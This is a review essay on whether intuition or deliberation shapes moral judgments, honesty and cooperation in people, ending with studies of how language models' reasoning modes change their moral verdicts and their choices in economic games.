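In a common test of honesty, each participant rolls a die in private and earns a bonus for reporting a six. Researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they can estimate how many did, because honest people will report a six about one time in six. If 40% of a group report a six, and people lied only to claim the bonus, then about (0.40 − 0.167)/0.833, or 28%, of those who rolled another number lied. Researchers can then compare this share between people who answer under time pressure and people who have time to think.

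Köbis and colleagues (2019) pooled experiments on intuition and lying in *Intuitive honesty versus dishonesty*. Promoting intuition made people lie more when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, but had no significant effect when the victim was a concrete person, such as another participant who would get less money.

One explanation is that people intuitively want to take the money but are also intuitively reluctant to hurt someone, and that these two intuitions cancel out when the victim is a real person. This resembles the hybrid model of moral dilemmas, in which two intuitions compete. But finding a significant effect for one kind of victim and not for the other does not by itself show that the two effects differ. Researchers also did not randomly assign the kind of victim to each experiment, and the experiments varied in other ways.

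The result for abstract victims is the opposite of what a simple version of the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Honesty usually benefits people in daily life for the same reasons as cooperation, because liars lose other people's trust. In a one-off task where nobody can catch them, people acting on habit should therefore be more honest than people who deliberate, since deliberation should make them realise that they can lie safely. A defender could reply that people have also learned that they can often get away with small lies to institutions, but we would need independent evidence of what people have learned before we could use the hypothesis to predict whether intuition favours honesty or lying.

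### Capraro's synthesis

Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, looked for one pattern behind all these results. His review and meta-analysis covers cooperation, altruism, truth-telling, deontological judgments, and positive and negative reciprocity (rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness). He concludes that intuition favours a set of habits related to self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed and avoid harming others, especially when harming others would put themselves at risk. They also dislike having less than others.

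This account explains more than the view that intuition is simply kind or simply selfish. People can be intuitively averse to pushing the man in Footbridge without intuitively wanting to give money away. This is consistent with the evidence on altruism, where intuition does not seem to make people more generous. A meta-analysis of dictator games cited by Kvarven and colleagues (2020) found that intuition reduced giving among men and had no effect among women.

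The account's prediction for cooperation is less obvious. A player who contributes $4 while the other three keep theirs earns $2, and each of the others earns $6, so an intuitive dislike of having less than others should discourage contributions, at least from people who expect the others to keep their money. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts instead that intuition will encourage contributions. The null result from the 21 laboratories could mean that these two tendencies cancel out or that neither exists. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling hurried and unhurried players what the others had contributed. If Capraro is right, time pressure should reduce contributions most when the others have given little.

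Capraro's pattern also depends on the results he pooled, several of which are small or uncertain, including the tiny average effect of deliberation on sacrificial dilemmas. For cooperation, most of the effect comes from telling people to follow their emotions. A theory that organises these findings can't be more reliable than they are, but it may help researchers decide what to test next.

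## Whether deliberation makes moral judgments more accurate

Even if deliberation reliably made people's judgments more utilitarian, it would make them more accurate only if utilitarian answers were more often right. Whether they are is a moral question, which can't be settled by counting how many people give each answer.

Some dilemmas may have no single right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. Sartre doubted that reasoning could settle the question. Even when people disagree about the answer, they can often agree on some signs of bad judgment.

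### Tests that do not require the right answer

| Test | Sign of bad judgment | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | The verdict depends on how or when someone reads about the case. | The difference is morally irrelevant. |
| Consistency | The person treats like cases differently. | The cases are alike in every way that matters. |
| Arguments | Weak arguments persuade the person as much as strong ones. | People can tell which arguments are strong without knowing which conclusion is right. |
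| Facts | The person ignores or mistakes a relevant fact. | The fact matters morally. |
| Stability | The verdict changes over time for no reason. | The two verdicts can't both be right. |

These tests require less agreement about ethics than counting utilitarian responses does, but they still require some. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the evidence, points out that calling a factor irrelevant is itself a moral claim, although some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of moral theories. For example, it is easier to agree that the order in which someone reads two stories is morally irrelevant than to agree that it doesn't matter whether a killer uses their hands or a lever.

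Passing the tests doesn't prove that moral judgments are accurate, either. Someone who approved of every killing would be consistent and stable. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) explain in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that psychologists can show that a way of forming moral judgments is unreliable, but not that a moral belief is justified.

### How much wording matters

The best-known test of whether wording changes people's choices is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. One will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option means that 400 people will die. Of the respondents who read about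 lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with only 22% of those who read about deaths.

Unless the two groups differed by chance, at least half of people would therefore choose differently depending on the wording. If one programme is right and the other wrong, those people choose wrongly in one of the two versions. A defender could reply that neither choice is wrong, since both programmes save 200 people on average. That would excuse switching between two acceptable options, but not calling the same act right under one description and wrong under another.

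McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on framing and moral judgment, with 49,564 participants. In the experiments that showed each version to different people, the average effect was *d* = 0.50 (interval 0.44 to 0.57). Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, and the trim-and-fill correction lowered the estimate to 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28). The corrected effect would raise support for an option from 50% to about 60%, and it is more than twice as large as either pooled estimate of how deliberation changes verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. More than four fifths of the framing estimates came from the disease problem or a modified version, so the average is a poorer guide to other moral questions.

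In an earlier review, Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable, because framing seemed to leave about 80% of them unchanged. McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between groups doesn't measure how many people framing affects. If framing moves 30% of people one way and 10% the other, the groups differ by only 20 points, although framing affects 40%.

### Philosophers who were asked to reflect

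If deliberation corrects such errors, they should be rarer among people who take extra time or have long practice in careful reasoning. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested both ideas with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

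All participants rated two trolley cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, and the other was either Push (a version of Footbridge) or Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever to drop someone into the path of the boxcar. They then answered two problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, one about lives saved and one about deaths.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first view, and by thinking about other versions of each case and other ways of describing it. A 15-second delay kept these participants from answering immediately after reading, and they could take longer. They spent about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49.

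| Judgment | One presentation | The other presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of flipping the switch | 3.2 when judged first | 4.2 when judged second |
| Rated Push and Switch equally | 24% with Switch first | 45% with Push first |
| Rated Drop and Switch equally | 46% with Switch first | 70% with Drop first |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% for lives saved | 79% for deaths |
| Other academics who chose the gamble | 43% for lives saved | 83% for deaths |

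The midpoint of the rating scale was 4, so flipping the switch seemed slightly good to people who judged it first and slightly bad to people who had just judged Push or Drop. The figures for the gamble come from the first disaster problem each person saw.

In one study, order and framing affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics, and reflection did not detectably reduce either effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the study would probably have detected a halving of the order effects on the trolley cases, but not a reduction of a quarter. It is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from brief reflection, but not against a small one.

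Participants told to reflect judged Push, and especially Drop, more harshly than participants who weren't, and fewer of them rated their two cases equally (39% vs. 54%). A deontologist could see these changes as an improvement, though a utilitarian could think they made the judgments worse. There was no evidence that reflection made people less sensitive to the order of the cases.

Many of the philosophers had presumably thought about these cases for years, even if fifteen seconds was too little time for serious moral thought. About 40% said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and 20% claimed expertise. Neither group showed smaller order effects, although these comparisons were less precise because the groups were smaller. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later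 studies have confirmed the main findings.

A defender could say that order is relevant because reading about Push makes people notice an objection that also applies to Switch. This is plausible for someone new to the cases, but less so for philosophers who already knew both. A similar defence of framing is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have affected the second disaster problem as much as the first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards the choice they had made under the opposite wording.

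Philosophers may also adjust their principles to fit their verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is better or worse to help several people by harming one in a personal, face-to-face way. Among philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said that personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. Other academics showed no detectable difference. In 2012 they had found that the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, but they did not replicate this in 2015. Though mixed, the evidence is a reason not to assume that trained thinkers use fixed principles to correct their reactions to cases.

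### Consistency in opposite directions

When people judge Drop and Switch separately, most disapprove of dropping the man but approve of diverting the trolley. They may be inconsistent simply because they never compare the cases. Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, therefore had people consider both cases at the same time. This made people more consistent, but some became consistent by approving of both acts and others by rejecting both.

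The researchers had good reason to expect a more utilitarian result. In studies of other decisions, comparing options side by side often makes people focus on outcomes. For example, when people see job offers separately, they tend to prefer a job that pays them and similar candidates $75,000 each over one that pays them $85,000 and similar candidates $95,000. When people see both offers together, they tend to prefer the second, which pays them more. With the trolley cases, comparison also strengthened the rule against causing harm.

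The people who approved of both acts disagree about each case with the people who rejected both, so becoming consistent can't have made both groups accurate. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect would say that both groups were wrong to stop distinguishing between the acts. Consistency is a good test of accuracy only for people who already agree that the cases are morally alike.

### Changes over a week

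Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Nearly half of the ratings changed by at least one point on a seven-point scale, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals were least common in the case of a surgeon who kills one patient to save five (8%), followed by Footbridge (10%).

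Reversing a verdict isn't a sign of bad judgment if the person has found a good reason to do so. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for such reasons when 241 participants returned for a third session. Changes made for a reason should usually last, but people who changed their verdict between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again. About 16% of people reported changing their mind after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and they accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions.

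More reflective people's verdicts were not clearly more stable. People with higher Cognitive Reflection Test scores reversed their verdicts slightly less often, while people who enjoyed thinking hard reversed theirs slightly more often. Actively open-minded thinking made no detectable difference.

Some of the instability may come from careless answers rather than changing moral views. If everyone had a fixed view but gave the opposite answer 8% of the time, about 15% of verdicts would reverse between two sessions. Either way, when a study asks people to deliberate and answer again, a change of verdict may have nothing to do with the deliberation.

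### Whether reasons change verdicts

Psychologists who doubt that reasoning matters much in moral judgment often cite moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a judgment even after admitting that they can't defend it. The usual examples are harmless taboo violations, such as secret incest between consenting adults. If people condemn the act but can't say why, their judgment may have come from intuition, and the reasons they gave may have had no effect on it.

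Another explanation, from Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong's *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (2019), is that people may condemn the act because it could have caused harm, even though it didn't, just as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. When the researchers drew attention to harms that could have occurred, participants judged the acts more severely. Many people were therefore sensitive to at least one reason, and those who couldn't state it under questioning may still have had it. The result doesn't show that concern about risk explains every case.

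People who have reasons for a moral decision can still resist new ones. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had participants choose one of two options in a dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both. They concluded that reasons usually don't change people's decisions. Ahmadi, in a similar Persian study, *اثرناپذیري تصمیم هاي اخلاقی از دلیل هاي منطقی*, also found that few people changed their decision. Participants rated the reasons on their own side more highly.

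These ratings could reflect bias, because people may look for faults only in arguments they dislike. But someone who refused to push because they found a particular reason convincing would rate that reason highly even without bias. It is also sensible to keep a verdict when the reasons against it are weak or familiar. How often people change their minds is therefore a poor measure of how well they reason. Researchers learn more by varying the quality of an argument, as Paxton and colleagues did when they compared strong and weak defences of incest.

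Prompts to reason can also change what people consider without making their judgments more accurate. In Ng and colleagues' study, thinking about reasons made participants more sensitive to moral norms, which is an improvement only if they had given norms too little weight.

### Judging from behind a veil of ignorance

Some interventions give people a particular way to think about a problem. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people could find fair principles for a society by imagining that they did not know their own place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that this "veil of ignorance" is appealing because people who don't know how a principle will affect them can't choose it out of self-interest.

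Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested the idea in seven experiments with 6,261 people. In Footbridge, some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people at risk. They would have a five in six chance of living if the bystander pushed, and a one in six chance otherwise. The researchers asked them what they would want the bystander to do, purely out of self-interest, and then asked them to judge the ordinary dilemma. These participants were more likely to approve of the push than those who had not done the exercise. The exercise also shifted choices towards the greater good in a medical dilemma and in a decision about giving real money to charity.

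Arithmetic alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. In one experiment, participants considered whether a self-driving car should hit a wall, killing its passenger, to spare nine pedestrians. Some imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which gave each of the ten people equal weight. Others imagined a nine in ten chance, which required the same sort of calculation but didn't give everyone equal weight. The first group later gave more utilitarian responses.

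In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that these findings support consequentialist ethics. But the veil-of-ignorance exercise makes this result likely, because a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone will usually choose whatever saves the most people, and has no reason to care whether the one person dies by someone's hand or by accident. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will object that the exercise hides the most important fact about Footbridge, which is that saving the others requires killing someone. Rawls rejected utilitarianism and thought that people behind the veil would choose to protect the worst off.

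The case that veil-of-ignorance reasoning improves judgment is stronger when people have a personal stake. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the younger patient, but they came to support it after imagining an equal chance of being either patient. The researchers found this in an initial study of 414 people and a replication with 1,276.

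Under most moral theories, a person's own age should not influence which patient they think deserves the ventilator. Removing that influence is therefore an improvement by a widely shared standard, whichever patient should get the ventilator. The footbridge case has no such bias to remove, because the participants are not on the track or the bridge.

### Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems

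In *Moral Tribes* and *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene argues more generally that people should rely less on intuition and more on deliberation, which he compares to a camera's manual mode, when a moral problem is unfamiliar. He reasons that automatic moral responses come from trial and error, through biological evolution, culture and personal experience, so they should work well for problems like those in which they developed. Where people lack that experience, a good automatic response would be luck, or what Greene calls a cognitive miracle.

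The argument fits Cushman and Crockett's account of stored action values well. But Footbridge is unfamiliar only in some respects. Although trolleys that a human body can stop are rare, it is not unusual for people to want to use others for a supposedly good purpose. Whether an intuition against doing so is reliable in this case depends on which description of the case matters, and the argument does not settle that.

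The philosopher Selim Berker raised a deeper objection to Greene's earlier arguments in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). Greene had argued that deontological verdicts depend on how personal a harm is, that this is morally irrelevant, and that people should therefore give those verdicts less weight. Berker replied that the claim of irrelevance is a moral judgment, which a brain scan can't support. Anyone who accepts that claim can discount the verdicts just by noticing that they depend on how personal the harm is, so the scans add nothing. Berker also pointed out that utilitarian verdicts may be insensitive to morally relevant factors.

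Greene agreed in 2014 that scientific findings don't imply moral conclusions by themselves, but replied that they can still be important when combined with a moral premise that nearly everyone accepts. If researchers found that juries punished defendants more harshly because of their race, the finding would discredit those verdicts, though that conclusion also depends on the premise that race is irrelevant to punishment.

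That is a good defence of using psychology in ethics, but it supports only part of what Greene wants to show. Most people would probably agree that it matters little whether the man falls from a push or through a trapdoor. Yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants gave Push an average badness of 5.3 and Drop only 4.5. If physical force is irrelevant, they misjudged one of the two. But they still rated Drop worse than Switch, at 3.7, so physical force explains only about half the gap between Push and Switch. To dismiss the rest, Greene would need to show that using someone as a means is also irrelevant, which deontologists deny. And because this evidence comes from ratings, it doesn't answer Berker's doubts about the brain data.

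Deliberation also starts from beliefs a person already holds. Someone who reasons that the bystander should push, for example, believes that death is bad, that five deaths are worse than one and that each person counts equally. If these beliefs rest on intuition, Greene can't recommend deliberation as a way to avoid intuition altogether. Unfamiliar problems may be hard for deliberation as well, since people have had no chance to learn which ways of reasoning about them work.

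Greene accepts that moral reasoning needs starting points, but he thinks some are safer than others. In *Moral Tribes* he argued that people from very different cultures can recognise the value of well-being and the idea of impartiality, so these can serve as a common standard when their intuitions conflict. Trusting such general values after reflection is different from trusting an immediate emotional reaction to a single act. However, nearly everyone also recognises that killing innocent people is wrong, so Greene needs a further argument for why minimising the total number of deaths should override that belief.

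Another difficulty is that approval of a sacrifice may also come from intuition, as evidence of utilitarian intuitions suggests. A warning against intuition in unfamiliar cases would then apply to both verdicts. Even if Greene is right that sacrificial dilemmas engage distinct emotional and rational processes, he would still need to show that the rational process is more accurate, because psychologists call it rational only in the sense that it works through outcomes. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) rejects the contrast between emotional common sense and reason more broadly, arguing that reasoning is fundamental to ordinary moral thought. He also defends moral knowledge against attempts to discredit it.

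Greene's argument is strongest as advice about when to think again. A novel problem is a good reason to check whether an intuition still applies, but someone who checks might refuse more firmly to push the man off the footbridge.

### Why people trust deliberation

People tend to think well of deliberation whether or not it has led to accurate answers. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, asked about 3,000 people to rate imaginary reasoners who faced complex problems. Some reasoners followed their intuition with little time or effort, while others reflected deeply. Some descriptions also stated whether the reasoner's past answers had been very accurate or very inaccurate.

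Participants rated deliberative reasoners as smarter and more trustworthy than intuitive ones, even when both had the same record of accuracy. They did so under time pressure and while remembering a pattern, so the preference itself seems intuitive.

The two reasoners had the same record, so the preference for the slower one can't reflect a difference in recorded accuracy and isn't evidence that deliberation works. Participants may have assumed that careful people do better on new problems, or they may simply admire effort. The ratings also concerned reasoning tasks rather than moral dilemmas. If the preference extends to moral judgments, people may trust a judgment more because someone deliberated over it, even when deliberation didn't make it more accurate.

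### When deliberation helps

Deliberation can help with problems that have right answers. When participants took their time, they chose the better share more often in Forst and Glöckner's study and the worse bowl of jellybeans less often in Tinghög and colleagues' study. In moral problems, extra time seems to help most when people have something specific to consider. Paxton and colleagues found that a strong argument persuaded people more than a weak one only when they had time to deliberate, though that result comes from a single experiment.

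New facts can also help. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* found that people revise their judgments of whether an act was fair when they learn more about its context. They do not always do so, since people tend to stick with a first decision and pay less attention to information that conflicts with it. Deliberation may matter more when the relevant fact is already in the story but easy to miss. That might explain why, in the study that Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe, only people with high working memory capacity took account of the victim's prospects. But the study compared different people and did not show that more time would have helped the rest.

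Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest addressing biases that survive reflection by changing how people encounter the choice, or by training them with feedback. Feedback is easier to provide for facts than for values. A doctor who gives the ventilator to the younger patient can find out whether that patient survived, and over many cases can get better at predicting survival. But the doctor can't learn from any later event whether 40 extra years of life should have outweighed the older patient's earlier arrival.

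## What the human evidence predicts for language models

Many language models can answer a question either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. Psychologists create a similar contrast in people by imposing deadlines or delays. If deliberation makes people more utilitarian, or more selfish, extra reasoning might do the same to a model, though this inference rests on doubtful assumptions. Researchers can also test the models directly.

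### What reasoning mode changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running all the text so far through the same series of calculations. With reasoning mode off, the model starts its answer straight after the question. With reasoning mode on, it first writes intermediate text, which the user may not see, and then answers using both the question and that text as input. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. The intermediate text works rather like working memory, because the model can write down a partial result and use it later.

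Some researchers call the two settings System 1 and System 2, after popular names for intuition and deliberation, an analogy that de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, use "only as a metaphor". To treat it as more than that, a researcher has to assume that:

- the model's immediate answer resembles human intuition;
- answering immediately imposes a limit that extra reasoning lifts;
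- the reasoning can change the answer.

The resemblance to intuition is doubtful because a model's immediate answer comes from training on text rather than from living among other people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, with reasoning turned off in the models that had it. They then added details that stated the good consequences, described someone's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. They also asked 132 people for their immediate intuitions about 20 of the scenarios. Among people, replacing a stranger with a relative increased rule-breaking choices most (12 percentage points), and stating the consequences increased them least (8 points). Most models responded most strongly to the consequences. The intervals for the human figures overlap heavily, so the order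 among people is uncertain. But if it holds, many models' immediate answers already depend most on consequences, which Greene's original dual-process model assigned to deliberation.

It is also unclear what limit reasoning mode removes. A model that answers immediately has no deadline, and the whole scenario is in its input. It can do fewer steps of calculation than a model that reasons first, which matters for a long proof but hardly at all for comparing one death with five. A higher reasoning-effort setting also doesn't always produce more reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting made almost no difference to how much two models wrote about arithmetic problems, and only a modest difference in other tasks. The setting seems to act mainly as an upper limit. Raising it may therefore fail to make a model deliberate more, just as a deadline can fail to stop people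 deliberating.

A model's reasoning might only justify a verdict the model would have given anyway. In some economic games the reasoning clearly changes the answer, but researchers have to check whether it does for each kind of question.

### Five predictions

| Account | Claim about people | Prediction for reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective model | Deliberation can override an intuition against harming someone. | Models approve of more sacrifices, at least in cases like Footbridge. |
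| Hybrid model | The stronger of two intuitions usually settles the verdict. | Few verdicts change, and those mostly on close questions. |
| Ng and colleagues' reasons experiments | Thinking of reasons makes people more sensitive to norms. | Models become more sensitive to norms. |
| Social heuristics hypothesis | Deliberation fits behaviour to the situation. | Models cooperate less in one-off games, but not where cooperation can pay. |
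| Framing studies | Brief reflection does not detectably reduce framing effects. | Models do not automatically become more consistent. |

Several of these predictions could be true together. For example, a language model could become more sensitive to norms and still change few verdicts. A researcher would also see few changes if the reasoning did nothing, so the changes support the hybrid model only if they cluster where the considerations are closely balanced. A small study of language models could easily miss the effect that the corrective model predicts if it is as small as the average effect in people, which is at most a few percentage points.

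### Switching reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) is the most direct test of moral verdicts. Madur gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off, asked each question three times in each setting, and compared the majority verdicts. The models also had to name the ethical theory their answer reflected.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Chosen theories that changed |
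|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning did not consistently shift the models towards utilitarianism. DeepSeek chose the utilitarian label 48% of the time with reasoning and 43% without. GPT-5.5 chose it 34% of the time with reasoning and 30% without, but it also chose the deontological label slightly more often with reasoning. The other three models hardly changed, and no model's shift was statistically significant.

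The models chose these labels to describe their own answers, so the labels don't show how many sacrifices the models approved. Only 15 of the 100 scenarios were trolley problems or similar cases, so the changed verdicts are weak evidence about sacrificial dilemmas in particular. All five models approved of flipping the switch in Switch, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, only Gemini approved of the push in Footbridge. It still approved with reasoning, and the one verdict that reasoning changed was on a different trolley problem.

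The results fit the hybrid model better. Madur's figures imply that reasoning changed about 25 verdicts across the five models. Only four of these changes (1% of verdicts) were on the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed without reasoning. The other 21 (about 20% of verdicts) were on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. If disagreement between models indicates a close question, reasoning mostly changed verdicts on close questions.

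But chance would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model approves of an act 80% of the time, with or without reasoning. If its verdict in each setting is the majority of three answers, the verdicts from two settings will still differ about 19% of the time. Some models did give different verdicts in identical runs, on as many as seven scenarios in a single setting. A second run without reasoning would have shown how many changes to expect from chance, just as two-response experiments need a control group that answers twice without extra thought.

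The amount of reasoning also varied widely. Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens, perhaps 25 words, although the setting allowed 1,024. Its 1% is therefore weak evidence about what long deliberation would do. Gemini could not switch reasoning off completely, so Madur compared minimal reasoning with low reasoning. The models' training data almost certainly included the classic dilemmas and what philosophers usually say about them, which may leave the models little to work out.

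### Norms and consistency

Sauter and Schirmer repeated part of their study with reasoning switched on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. In the scenarios without added details, both models became slightly more likely to break the rule, by less than two percentage points. If reasoning made models give more weight to norms, they should have become less likely to break it. With reasoning, stated consequences influenced Qwen3-8B less (11.6 points instead of 17.5) but GPT-5.1 slightly more (6.2 instead of 5.3). These results don't show a general move towards norms, but they aren't strong evidence against one, because the choice to break a rule depends on the weight given to both norms and outcomes.

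Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found a similar stability in medical decisions. They gave seven models, with reasoning on and off, a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their own health, for instance by drinking heavily. Reasoning led five of the seven to rate that patient as more responsible, which brought their ratings closer to people's. Most models still favored choosing between the patients at random, and if anything reasoning strengthened this preference. In the earlier human study, 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient who had not damaged their own health.

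When models rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for fairness. This could reflect greater weight on a norm of equal treatment. But the patients were medically equivalent, so the scenario set equal treatment against personal responsibility and can't show whether a model gives more weight to a norm or to a better outcome.

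The evidence on consistency is mixed too. Madur included ten scenarios in two wordings. Claude and DeepSeek gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs without reasoning and on nine with it, while the other models' scores didn't change. Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed in the people's age, race, occupation or other characteristics. Reasoning seemed to help with these. The number of scenarios with conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini.

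Some of those conflicts were not mistakes. Without reasoning, DeepSeek excused a theft by an unemployed parent whose children hadn't eaten for two days, but didn't excuse a theft by a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. Most people would see a moral difference between the two. A model that judged both thefts alike would score better on Madur's measure, even though its judgment would arguably be worse. The results are compatible with the prediction from the framing studies, but none of the language-model studies tested the classic framing problems.

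### Cooperation

The most striking match with a theory about people comes from economic games. Li and Shirado (2025) borrowed the title of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* from the 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak. They had models play a one-off public goods game in which four players each chose to contribute 100 points or keep them. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

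| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 93% |

Only the last row compares a model with itself. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering, so the 76-point gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. This is like comparing reflective people with unreflective ones instead of randomly assigning some people a deadline. Differences in training can have large effects. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, cooperated 50% and 15% of the time. Which developer made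 a model predicted its cooperation better than whether it was a reasoning model.

Claude's drop of six points is much smaller, though by a rough calculation it is just significant (*p* ≈ 0.03). Reasoning had a larger effect when Claude decided how many of its 100 points to give a partner, lowering the average gift from 41 to 32.

Li and Shirado also varied reasoning within GPT-4o. When they made it write out several steps before deciding, cooperation fell from 96% to about a third. When they had it answer, then told it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again, cooperation fell by more than half. Because the weights stayed the same, these results show more clearly than the gap between GPT-4o and o1 that written reasoning can change a decision. The wording of the reflection prompt may have contributed to the drop, because a request to reconsider could suggest that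 the first answer was wrong. The same problem could arise when people are told to deliberate.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and tests on newer ones show no general fall in cooperation. In Affonso's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one with thinking, cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. De Melo and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. De Melo and colleagues warn that the newer and older models differ in more than reasoning. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but had not done so in the main runs with the older ones.

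These were repeated games, where the social heuristics hypothesis predicts that deliberation won't reduce cooperation. The last round is closer to a one-off game because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Against generous opponents, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude 4.6 always cooperated, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the opponent's reputation and facial expression. If deliberation about payoffs reliably produced selfishness, all three should have defected.

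Older reasoning models did worse in repeated games than the hypothesis implies. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, the copies could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. These comparisons again involve different models. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the team could afford only one run at the high setting.

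Two other studies varied how much the same model reasoned. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that written reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation by 93 points in a trust game. This was the model's worst result among four games, and capable models often cooperated fully in the simpler games with or without reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Gemini played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to itself. At all four levels of reasoning effort, it defected when similarity was low and cooperated when similarity was higher. High effort made the switch much sharper, close to what maximising expected payoff would produce. Reasoning may therefore make a model more or less cooperative depending on which choice has the higher expected payoff. This resembles the general idea behind the social heuristics hypothesis, but not its claim that immediate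 answers are cooperative.

### Models that deliberate together

Reasoning can also happen in conversation. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies. Each group discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. In personal dilemmas, all six models became more accepting of the sacrifice, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Their judgments of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

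This looks like what the corrective model predicts, since extra deliberation made models more utilitarian in the cases where aversion to harm should be strongest. But each copy in a group also reads the others' opinions and is told to reach a shared judgment, so it may be conforming. A fairer test would compare the group with a single model that writes as much as the whole group does.

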